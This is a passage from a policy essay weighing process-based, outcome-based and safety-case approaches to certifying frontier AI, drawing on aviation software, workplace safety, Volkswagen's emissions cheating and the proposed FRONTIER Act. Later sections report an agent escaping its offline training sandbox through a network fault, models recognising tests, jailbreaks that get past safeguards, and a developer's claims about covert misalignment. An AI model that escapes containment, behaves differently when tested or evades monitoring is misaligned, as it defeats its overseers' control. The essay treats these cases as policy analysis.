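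One objection is that this flexibility leaves the rules with little content. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems have no common purpose for a regulator to target, so rules for them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." It recommends regulating particular uses instead. That works for hiring or medical diagnosis, where an employer or a hospital is responsible for the use. It is much less effective against someone who asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen, because no law on uses will make that person apply for approval.

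### A reason not to look

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm's decision in two stages. The firm decides whether to plan, then learns from planning what it would gain or lose by carrying out the plan, and decides whether to do so. Without regulation, it plans if it expects the gain to exceed the cost of planning, and it carries out the plan if doing so would bring a gain. When firms would gain from acting but expect too little gain to plan, the law only needs to require planning. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals. It required firms to study how to use less but not to act on the study, and about 80 percent of surveyed facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

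Frontier safety is often a harder case, because a useful precaution may cost the developer more than the developer gains from it. The law then has to require developers both to make plans and to carry them out, which gives firms a reason to avoid finding hazards. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm has a 10 percent chance of discovering a way to save $1 million, so looking is worth $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10 percent chance that it discovers a hazard the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix, looking is worth minus $100,000, even before the cost of the study.

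A biology evaluation creates the same incentive. If its model scores high, the developer has to add safeguards that annoy some customers, so it benefits from a low score. A process-based criterion for frontier AI therefore has to specify how hard the developer must try to elicit the model's capabilities, and an assessor has to check the elicitation as well as the score.

### How regulators approve airliner software

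Aviation regulators want each type of catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and software now helps fly the aircraft. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure. The 3/*n* bound leads to a similarly impractical figure.

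Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

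The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that failures are independent enough would take as much testing as measuring the tiny failure rate directly.

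The industry had already settled on a different approach. It published the first DO-178 guidelines for airborne software in 1982, eleven years before Butler and Finelli explained why such an approach was necessary. According to Holloway's *Explicate ‘78* (2015), compliance with the 1992 edition, DO-178B, was the main route to approval for about two decades. Regulators recognized its successor in 2013.

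DO-178B grades software by the worst harm its failure could cause. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts 66 objectives for Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and 28 for Level D, where it would be minor. The objectives cover plans, requirements, reviews, tests and control over changes, and people independent of the development team must do some of this work. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At Level A, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the code's branches. If no test reaches a piece of code, either that code does something the requirements don't call for or the requirements are not detailed enough.

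It isn't obvious why meeting more of these objectives should make failures rarer, since none of them is a failure rate. Rushby, drawing on earlier researchers, answers that meeting them provides evidence that the software has no faults. Suppose experience shows that a process leaves a dangerous fault in one program in 100. The next program from that process then has a 99 percent chance of containing none, and a program without dangerous faults won't fail dangerously however many hours it flies. Additional objectives are worthwhile if they make a remaining fault less likely.

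### What AI certifiers can't borrow

That argument fails for frontier models. In airborne software, a fault is a departure from the requirements, but nobody can write down the correct response to everything people might ask a general-purpose model. The model's behavior comes from training, so engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights as they would to lines of code. And because the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, nobody can start by assuming a 99 percent chance that a model's safeguards have no faults. A good process may leave fewer faults or make them harder to find, which is valuable, but it can't justify claiming there are none.

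Rushby also attributes aviation's record partly to conditions outside the guidelines. Investigators study accidents and near-misses, and their findings go into later standards. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, and new generations arrive only every 10 or 20 years, so committees have time to agree on revisions. The few companies that build aircraft systems mostly have long experience and a strong safety culture. Engineers employed by the manufacturers but approved by the Federal Aviation Administration follow each project.

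AI certifiers can copy the last of these fairly easily if they can keep the reviewers independent. The others will take longer, because frontier models change within months and have no long accident record. A list of good practices for frontier AI is therefore based mostly on what experts expect to help, whereas many of DO-178B's objectives are based on past failures.

Aviation also shows that a sound development process can produce a dangerous system. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software relied on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software largely did what its requirements specified. Boeing had written unsafe requirements and underestimated how dangerous a malfunction would be, and checking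 code against requirements can't correct such mistakes. Similarly, auditing a developer's compliance with a weak frontier AI framework can't correct the framework.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

The best-known process certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in December 2023. Certification companies typically do a full audit every three years and shorter ones in the years between. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

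Clause 4 requires the organization to decide which of its activities the certificate will cover. Clause 5 makes senior managers responsible for an AI policy. Clause 6, which contains most of what matters for safety, requires the organization to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its own risks against them, choose how to treat those risks, and consider how its systems could affect people and society. Managers must approve whatever risk remains. The later clauses require the organization to carry out its plans, measure the results, audit itself and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, including one for documented testing, but the organization can omit a control if it records a justification.

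An auditor can check nearly all of this, and two auditors would probably agree. But the organization writes the risk criteria, chooses the tests and accepts the remaining risk. If a developer decided to tolerate a 1-in-100 chance each year of enabling a mass-casualty attack and documented the decision properly, clause 6 would not rule that out. The standard has to suit hospitals, banks and small software firms as well as frontier developers, so it could hardly set a limit for biological weapons. But a certificate under the standard reveals little about a frontier model's safety. The standard has the same focus on internal controls that California's legislature adopted in the last days of SB 813.

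Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, classify ISO/IEC 42001 as a tool that organizations use mainly to govern themselves. In their method, outside assessors interview the people responsible for a system and also examine its data, models and experimental results, because either kind of evidence alone is incomplete. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes, and they say that showing this would take long studies across many fields.

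### What the European code adds

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice is much more specific. It gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only this chapter and Meta refused to sign.

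| Subject | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other severe risks its model poses |
| Acceptable risk | Risk tiers based on capabilities, with a safety margin | Where each tier begins, how wide the margin is, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Capability evaluations | Rigorous methods, with elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do | Which tests to run and what the scores mean |
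| Security | Protection for the weights against named kinds of attacker | Which attackers the security must stop, beyond a required minimum |
| Serious incidents | Reports to authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |

The code's clause on elicitation is better than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 because it addresses the developer's incentive not to test too thoroughly for capabilities. The code also requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report around the time of release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what circumstances would invalidate that reasoning. Officials can then see and dispute a judgment that would otherwise be hidden. But the developer still makes that judgment first, and two developers with similar models can define their risk tiers differently while both following the code.

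While the code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued that outside assessment should be compulsory, because developers would otherwise write and grade their own tests. They proposed an exemption for developers that searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final code similarly requires independent evaluators by default but excuses a developer that can't find qualified ones, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. This is a sensible concession to a young industry, although a developer that wanted to avoid outside evaluation could presumably make its call unattractive to evaluators.

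Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

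The Commission is therefore in a much stronger position than an ISO auditor, because it can challenge the substance of a developer's decision as well as the paperwork. But the fines are for breaking the act, which requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks without saying how far to reduce them. If a signatory has followed its own framework, the Commission would have to argue that the framework was too weak, and to win it would need its own view of acceptable risk.

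### Whether certified management lowers harm

The best evidence in favor of process certification comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing workers' health and safety, with the same cycle of planning, checking and correcting as ISO/IEC 42001. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel combined records from large certification companies with US government injury data. They compared certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones before and after certification.

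Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than others, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. After allowing for this, the three researchers estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 percent. Some selection bias may remain, because a company that has just hired an energetic safety manager might both seek a certificate and have fewer accidents, even if the certificate does nothing.

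How much selection matters depends on who is using the certificate. A customer choosing between suppliers only needs to know that certified workplaces are safer, whatever the reason. A government that makes certification compulsory needs the certificate to cause the improvement, because careless firms will have to get one too. Likewise, a voluntary certificate might identify the careful frontier developers but do little to make the rest safer once a law required it.

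Studies of compulsory planning avoid part of this problem, since the firms don't choose whether to take part. Coglianese and Crum cite work by the economist Lori Bennear, who compared roughly 31,000 manufacturing plants in American states with and without pollution-planning laws. Fourteen states adopted such laws in the 1990s, and the plants under them cut their toxic releases by more than the other plants did. This is stronger evidence than the figures for Massachusetts alone. The use of toxic chemicals there fell by 41 percent between 1990 and 1999, but many nearby states without such a program also reduced toxic emissions faster than the national average.

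The results for food are harder to interpret. After American meat plants began writing safety plans, *Salmonella* became 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product. But there was no comparison group, and many of the plans were poor. When officials examined 47 plants closely in 2000 and 2001, they found significant violations in 44, usually because the plant had not fully analyzed its hazards. Even incomplete plans may have helped, or something else may have made the meat cleaner.

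Together, these studies make it likely that required planning reduces harm somewhat in ordinary industries. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, where firms may get less feedback on whether their procedures work. A factory that manages safety badly has cuts, burns and falls every month, so a manager can see whether a new procedure reduces them, but a developer whose safeguards against biological misuse are too weak may see nothing unusual until an attack happens. Process criteria should therefore work better for AI harms that happen often, such as bad medical advice or successful prompt injections, than for the catastrophes that most frontier AI laws address.

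### The biology case as a process-based criterion

The IVO in the running example must decide whether a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. A process-based criterion would replace that question with a list of duties, and a demanding version might look like this.

| The developer must | An assessor could check | An unsafe model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Describe who might misuse the model and how, and have outside biologists review the description | The dated document, the reviewers' comments and the replies | The description omits the route that an attacker takes |
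| Decide before testing which scores will trigger stronger safeguards | When staff set the threshold and when they ran the first test | The threshold is too high |
| Test the version it will release, with refusals removed, and record the elicitation effort | Model identifiers, logs and staff hours | Staff spend the hours on weak methods |
| Pay outside specialists to attack the safeguards for 200 hours | Contracts, qualifications and attack logs | The worst flaw takes 300 hours to find |
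| Fix every successful attack or record why not | A list of attacks matched to fixes and retests | The fixes stop those attacks but not variations on them |
| Have an executive outside the sales department sign the release decision and give reasons | The signature, the minutes and interviews with staff | The executive accepts a risk that the public would refuse |
| Monitor use and reconsider the decision after specified events | Alerts, response times and later decisions | The attacker looks like an ordinary student |

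Two competent assessors would usually agree about the middle column, so the criterion is concrete. It would also catch some failures, such as testing the wrong version or deciding what a score meant only after seeing it. A developer that carried out all seven duties would very probably release safer models than one that carried out none.

Suppose the specialists break through after 150 hours. The developer blocks that attack, repeats the test to confirm the fix, and nobody finds another way in during the remaining 50 hours. The executive writes that one success in 200 hours compares well with competitors' results, judges the remaining risk acceptable and signs. A month after release, someone rewords the original attack and obtains usable instructions for making a pathogen. The records are complete, and the assessor who certified the process made no mistake.

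The IVO could prevent some of this by also judging whether the threat model was thorough, the attackers were skilled and the executive's reasons were good. This would be worth doing, but the assessors would need expertise in biology and AI, and they would disagree more often. Coglianese and Lazer warn that where regulators can't specify good results, they may also struggle to specify good management. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans themselves. The department also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* in the meat, so a plant could fail even if its records were perfect.

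## Should a certificate rest on results?

The limits on bacteria in meat are outcome-based criteria. Many supporters of IVOs want certifiers to judge AI the same way, by what a model does rather than by how carefully its developer worked.

### The case for testing the product

Supporters of outcome standards build on Hadfield and Clark's proposal that the government set the required result and licensed certifiers compete to find the best way of checking it. When someone invents a better test, a certifier can adopt it without waiting for a new law. Fathom prefers outcome standards to rules about audit methods because they "fix what 'safe enough' means, rather than only how to measure it."

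Such a criterion would also fail a developer that kept perfect records and released a dangerous model. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Hadfield contrasts verification with an audit of whether a company kept its word, and calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves." The federal government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after the model's launch. Anthropic disputed that the technique behind the order was dangerous and noted that rival models could do the same. Hadfield complains that nobody had a neutral way to settle the dispute. Better process records would not have helped much, because the two sides disagreed about what the model could do.

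Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. He argues that if Congress wrote today's technical standards into law, they would soon be wrong, and that even the model might stop being the right thing to regulate, for example if customers' modifications came to matter more. King expects a market for verification to attract engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. IVOs would build track records, and the government would revoke the licenses of those that did biased or shoddy work. Ball adds that certifiers could use AI to write evaluations and monitor developers, and that some could specialize, for instance in open-weight models.

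The argument for keeping test methods out of statutes is strong because tests have become saturated so quickly. It is less clear that IVOs could measure results. Hadfield concedes that the tests don't exist yet and treats this as a reason to license private verifiers. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce now depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and a market of paying customers would bring in money and talent. That may be a good way to fund the science, but the first IVOs would be selling safety tests that they were still developing.

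Competition also improves only the qualities that customers can see and want. King writes that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. A developer will notice delays and high fees, but it may never learn that its IVO missed a rare danger, and it may not want to pay for a stricter IVO. The government therefore has to reward strictness, and to do that it needs to be able to tell which IVOs' clients are safer.

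### Why crash tests work for cars

In a crash test, a laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a set speed while sensors in a dummy record the forces on it. The dummy is a proxy for a person, and researchers can check how good a proxy it is. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year and many more are injured, so researchers can find out whether cars with good ratings protect people better.

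Manufacturers still design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, began crash-testing the front corner of cars on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened their designs. Four years later, the institute ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating again. Nobody had cheated, but some manufacturers had improved mainly the side that the institute tested.

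The institute discovered this with only seven more crash tests. An IVO can and should also vary its tests, but it has no record of biological attacks with which to check whether models that score well cause fewer attacks.

### Signs before and after harm

Safety engineers distinguish between lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators, which warn of it beforehand. The choice of indicator matters because disasters can have different causes from common accidents. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had taken improving injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Those rates mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar injuries.

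The American oil industry responded with four tiers of indicators. The top two count leaks of dangerous material, separated by severity. The third counts occasions when a safety system had to act, such as the opening of a pressure-relief valve, and the fourth covers measures of maintenance and training. Leaks are far more common than explosions and share some of their causes, so managers can learn from them before anyone dies.

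Frontier AI offers some similar indicators.

| Indicator for biological misuse | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that a model helped to make possible | Lagging | Too rare to count, and too late to prevent |
| Near misses, such as a plot that police stop after a model has given real help | Lagging for the safeguard, leading for an attack | Someone has to discover them |
| Detected misuse, such as blocked requests and banned accounts | Leading | The count also rises when monitoring improves |
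| Expert hours needed to break the safeguards | Leading | Attackers may have more time or better ideas than testers |
| Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge | Leading | The link to actual harm is uncertain |

Certifiers would mostly have to rely on the last three. For more common harms they could use results, such as Ball's suggested count of incidents in which a covered developer's models injure people or damage property. This could work well for fraud or bad medical advice, given enough cases and an adjustment for how many people use each model. But a low fraud rate would be as poor a guide to the risk of biological attacks as BP's injury rates were to the risk of explosions. Fathom's plan would therefore make verification compulsory where results are hardest to observe.

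Suppose a careful IVO approves only models with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, while a careless one approves models with a 1-in-100 chance. Each oversees five models for ten years, or 50 model-years. The careful IVO has a 95 percent chance of a clean record (0.999⁵⁰), and the careless one has a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰). An official who doesn't know which IVO is which, and learns that one has had a clean decade, should be only about 61 percent confident that it is the careful one. Insurers pricing the same risk would have just as little evidence.

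Near misses could supply some of the evidence. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Some of these events would happen well before a disaster. The security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was a warning of this kind.

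The definition is much weaker for misuse. Suppose someone gets past a model's safeguards and obtains usable instructions for making a pathogen, and police arrest the person before anyone is hurt. Nobody has stolen the weights, the model has not escaped or deceived its developer, and the catastrophic risk has not led to harm. The developer would apparently not have to report the incident, though it may be the most informative kind short of an attack. Congress could add such cases to the list. But if an IVO's license depended on how many of them its clients reported, both the IVO and its clients would have a reason not to look for them.

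### How Volkswagen passed

A company can find a way to produce a required result only during the test, even when regulators know exactly what result they want and can measure it precisely. American rules limited the nitrogen oxides in diesel exhaust to 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators measured these emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from clues such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on in the laboratory and cut them back on the road, where emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

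Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit. California's regulators ran more tests and refused to approve Volkswagen's next models, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

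Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash show in *The Law of the Test* (2017) that the scandal was part of a longer history of engineering for emissions tests. In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines reached a settlement worth about $1 billion with the US government over engines that met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the highway. When a regulator enforces a standard through a fixed test, companies have a strong incentive to satisfy the test. Coglianese argues in another 2017 article, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, that performance-based rules work only as well as regulators can specify, measure and monitor the performance they want.

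An AI developer's test results could misrepresent how its model behaves in use even if the developer wrote no cheating software, since models already recognize some tests on their own. The developer could also train a model on questions like those an IVO is known to use, which might raise the score without making the model safer in other situations. IVOs can partly copy the road test by opening ordinary accounts and attacking the model without warning, or by sampling real conversations with users' names removed. These checks would show whether customers get the same safeguards that the IVO tested.

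But the West Virginia researchers could measure the pollutant itself. An IVO testing a deployed AI system would still see only refusals, answers and successful attacks, and would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe from them. Unannounced tests can catch a developer whose product behaves differently in use than in testing, but they can't correct a measure that doesn't track the danger.

### When an IVO would lose its license

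The FRONTIER Act was also meant to hold the certifier responsible for results. Fathom praised the July bill for letting the government revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. Trahan's updated bill, which Targeted News Service reports she summarized on November 19, 2026, still relies on IVOs, so Congress still has to decide how to discipline them.

Under the July text, an IVO loses its license over a failed model unless it can prove that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, that the developer did not make the correction, and that its own work was not deficient. This exception makes sense, because an IVO has no power to repair a client's model. But it also gives the IVO a reason to list every possible weakness and recommend the most demanding remedy for each. The IVO keeps its license if the developer ignores the recommendations, as long as the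 relevant problem was on the list, but loses it if the developer carries them all out and the model still fails. Officials would struggle to pick out the few important warnings in a report that contains 80.

Whether an IVO would be that cautious depends on how likely someone is to notice its mistakes. Suppose its license is worth $50 million in future profit, and an unwelcome warning costs it $1 million in extra work and lost goodwill. The IVO thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate. If officials would certainly discover the failure, staying silent has an expected cost of $5 million, so the IVO should warn. If officials discover only one failure in 100, the expected cost of silence is $50,000. An IVO that considered only money would then stay silent even if it were certain the safeguards were inadequate, because its expected loss would be only $500,000.

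The same rule can therefore lead to too many warnings about visible problems and too few about hidden ones. For catastrophic risks, too few warnings is the greater danger. Professional pride and the bill's ban on knowing misrepresentation would restrain IVOs somewhat, but developers would still choose which IVO to hire.

Under the bill, a model fails if its risk was too high compared with its benefits, even if it hurt no one, so the government doesn't have to wait for a disaster. This is an improvement on California's January 2026 draft, which required the model to have caused a material harm. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. A second team could show that the first had tested the wrong version of a model or missed an attack that was already public. But if the two teams merely disagreed about the probability of a catastrophe, officials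 would have no obvious way to decide which was right.

They would also need expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft had authorized $100 million a year for the federal center then in charge, and special powers to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill gave most of the responsibilities to the new Under Secretary but omitted these provisions. Without expert staff, officials would probably rely on the bill's other grounds for revocation, such as failing to follow an approved plan or losing independence. Those are easier to prove, but they concern how an IVO works rather than the results it gets.

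An IVO could also lose its license over a mistake it discovers itself. Suppose it approves a model and learns four months later that everyone had missed a dangerous ability. It must report within seven days that its earlier finding no longer holds. It recommends an adequate correction, and the developer fixes the problem the next day. Read literally, the July text would still require the government to revoke the IVO's license, because the developer didn't ignore its advice.

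Officials would probably look for a way around this, but an IVO couldn't be sure they would find one. It would therefore have a reason to delay concluding that it had been wrong, just when the public most needs to hear from it. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations. Congress could protect IVOs in the same way if the original error was neither reckless nor deliberate.

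The exception leaves another gap because a developer that ignores an IVO's good advice faces no explicit penalty, while the IVO keeps its license. ARI, an advocacy group, complained that the bill left decisions about releasing dangerous models to their developers. Fathom also asked for stronger ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without them, an IVO could assess a model correctly but have little effect on it.

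### The biology case as an outcome-based criterion

The IVO assessing safeguards against biological misuse could use a criterion like this one:

> People with a science degree but no training in virology must be at most 5 percentage points more likely to complete a harmless stand-in for the weapon task with the model than similar people using only the internet. Those with the model use it as customers receive it and may try any attack on its safeguards that they can find.

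The developer could meet this requirement with better training, filters, account checks or any other method. An IVO would randomly split volunteers into two groups, one with the model and one without. Graders who didn't know which group each volunteer was in would then judge the results.

The study would have to be large. Let *p* be the success rate with the internet alone and *m* the largest increase the criterion allows. If the model makes no difference, each group needs about 12.4 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² people to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger increase with 95 percent confidence. The table assumes that *p* is 5 percent.

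| Largest increase allowed | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 235 | 470 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,470 | 2,940 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,900 | 11,800 |

If each person needed weeks in a laboratory, even 470 people would be hard to recruit and supervise. A model could also double the success rate, from 5 percent to 10 percent, and still meet the 5-point limit. An IVO that wanted a tighter limit would probably have to replace the laboratory work with written plans, which are easier to produce and grade but are less direct evidence of the danger.

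Suppose the model passes, but someone later gets usable instructions by rewording an old attack, as in the process-based version of this case. This time the IVO can give the new attack to 60 fresh volunteers and compare them with 60 who have only the internet. If 18 succeed with the model and 3 without it, the increase is 25 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true increase is probably at least 14 points, so the model is well over the limit when that attack is available. The IVO can therefore withdraw the certificate after a fairly small study, though granting it took a much larger one, and doesn't have to wait for a real attack.

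The developer might object that ordinary novices would never have found the rewording. The IVO could test this by telling another group that an attack exists and letting them search for it. If the developer says it has blocked the attack, the IVO can repeat the study on the corrected version. If either side doubts the grading, a second team can grade the same work without seeing the first scores.

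They might also disagree about the stand-in. The developer could argue that growing a harmless virus is much easier than making a dangerous one, so the volunteers' success exaggerates the risk. A critic could reply that people willing to kill would work longer than paid volunteers. Virologists might narrow the disagreement by comparing the two tasks step by step. To settle it, someone would have to measure how often novices can make the real pathogen, and no IVO should run that experiment.

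## Can a structured argument do better than a checklist?

The two sides in the dispute over the harmless stand-in could agree on how many volunteers succeeded and still disagree about what that implies for a real attack. In a safety case, the developer writes down this kind of reasoning by stating a conclusion about safety, breaking it into smaller claims, giving evidence for each, and listing assumptions and doubts. An assessor can then accept some steps and challenge others.

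*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. A model might be safe enough for a hundred vetted biologists to use but far too dangerous to release to the public.

British industry has used safety cases for decades. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that operators make a case for the safety of each installation. Since the 1990s, North Sea operators have needed the regulator to accept a platform's safety case before they can run it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) brought the idea to AI, proposing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that such cases could also help companies keep the promises they made in Seoul, but lists open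 questions about method.

### A safety case for the biology example

In the running example, the developer can't argue that its model is incapable of helping, because its own evaluations show that it can. The argument has to rest on the safeguards. Its top claim might be that offering the model to the public for a year with these safeguards adds no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. The rest of the argument could be outlined like this.

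| Claim | Evidence | Stated assumption | Where an assessor would press |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has considered every serious route to misuse | A threat model that outside biologists have reviewed | Attackers will use routes that experts foresee | Whether any partner has a version with weaker filters |
| Few would-be attackers can get past the filters | 200 hours of attacks by specialists | Attackers are no more skilled or patient than the specialists | Which version the specialists attacked, and what happens if someone shares a successful method |
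| Staff will catch most of those who do | Staff caught 45 of 50 planted accounts | Attackers behave like the planted accounts | Whether someone could spread the work over several accounts |
| Most people who obtain instructions will still fail in the laboratory | Studies of volunteers doing a harmless stand-in | The stand-in is about as hard as the real task | Virologists' comparison of the two tasks |
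| Nobody will steal the weights | Inspected controls and a failed theft by a hired team | No major intelligence service will try | Whether that assumption is reasonable for this model |
| The developer will notice if a claim stops being true, and act in time | Alerts, and a named executive who can withdraw the model | Someone is watching on weekends | How long the last emergency shutdown took |

The developer could link the claims with numbers. Suppose twenty people a year would seriously attempt an attack. If 1 in 20 gets past the filters, 1 in 10 of those avoids detection, and 1 in 1,000 of those then succeeds because of the model's help, the annual risk is 20 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, so the top claim appears to hold.

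A good assessor would find several problems. Five misses in 50 planted accounts are consistent with a true miss rate of about 1 in 5, which alone would double the risk. The calculation leaves out theft of the weights and unforeseen routes, and the steps it does include already use up the whole allowance. If one person publishes a working attack, all twenty may get past the filters, which would raise the risk to 1 in 500.

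The developer has also treated the steps as unrelated. Someone clever enough to defeat the filters is probably better than average at avoiding detection and at laboratory work. If half of the people who get past the filters also avoid detection, and 1 in 100 of those succeeds, the risk is 1 in 200, fifty times the limit. Even without knowing the right figures, the assessor can see that the developer hasn't justified its own.

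Writing the argument out can also expose a weakness that a list of duties would hide. In the process-based version of this example, the developer fulfilled its duty to pay for 200 hours of attacks, but had to fix the safeguards after 150. The second claim in the table is about the filters customers will face, which the specialists had attacked for only 50 hours. An assessor who has to connect the hours to the claim is more likely to notice this and ask for attempts to reword the old attack.

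Brundage and colleagues call the more general mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a company may defend its public model well but guard an internal one poorly. Components that are safe alone may also be unsafe in combination. A safety case doesn't prevent such errors, but its explicit top claim at least gives the assessor something to compare the evidence with.

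### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases during a pause in its own training. On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI had meant to keep offline during a training run found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

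OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

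OpenAI has since described its safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. A model must pass one review before employees can use it in their ordinary work and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that each review covers the model and its safeguards, and that the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

The argument has to change from stage to stage. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. Once employees use a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Containment then offers much less assurance, and the company needs evidence about how the model behaves.

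The September incident shows how a written argument can help after something goes wrong. Such an argument might have claimed that models in training could not reach the internet, that monitoring would catch an escape, and that staff would stop it quickly. Only the second claim would have been true. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers between models and the internet, and it now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got through. A central control system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An assessor can match each change to the claim it is meant to repair and test whether it does so.

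OpenAI still judges its own argument. An internal safety advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This is better than an undocumented decision, but a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to find its own case convincing.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and outsiders have reviewed parts of them. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) closely resembles a safety case. It assesses the risk that models will pursue harmful aims their developer didn't intend, and bases that assessment on eight numbered claims.

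The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also expects known misalignment to do little harm, considers it very unlikely that severe and pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, and says its precautions would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. It is less confident about pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected, where it calls catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated." The seventh claim is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

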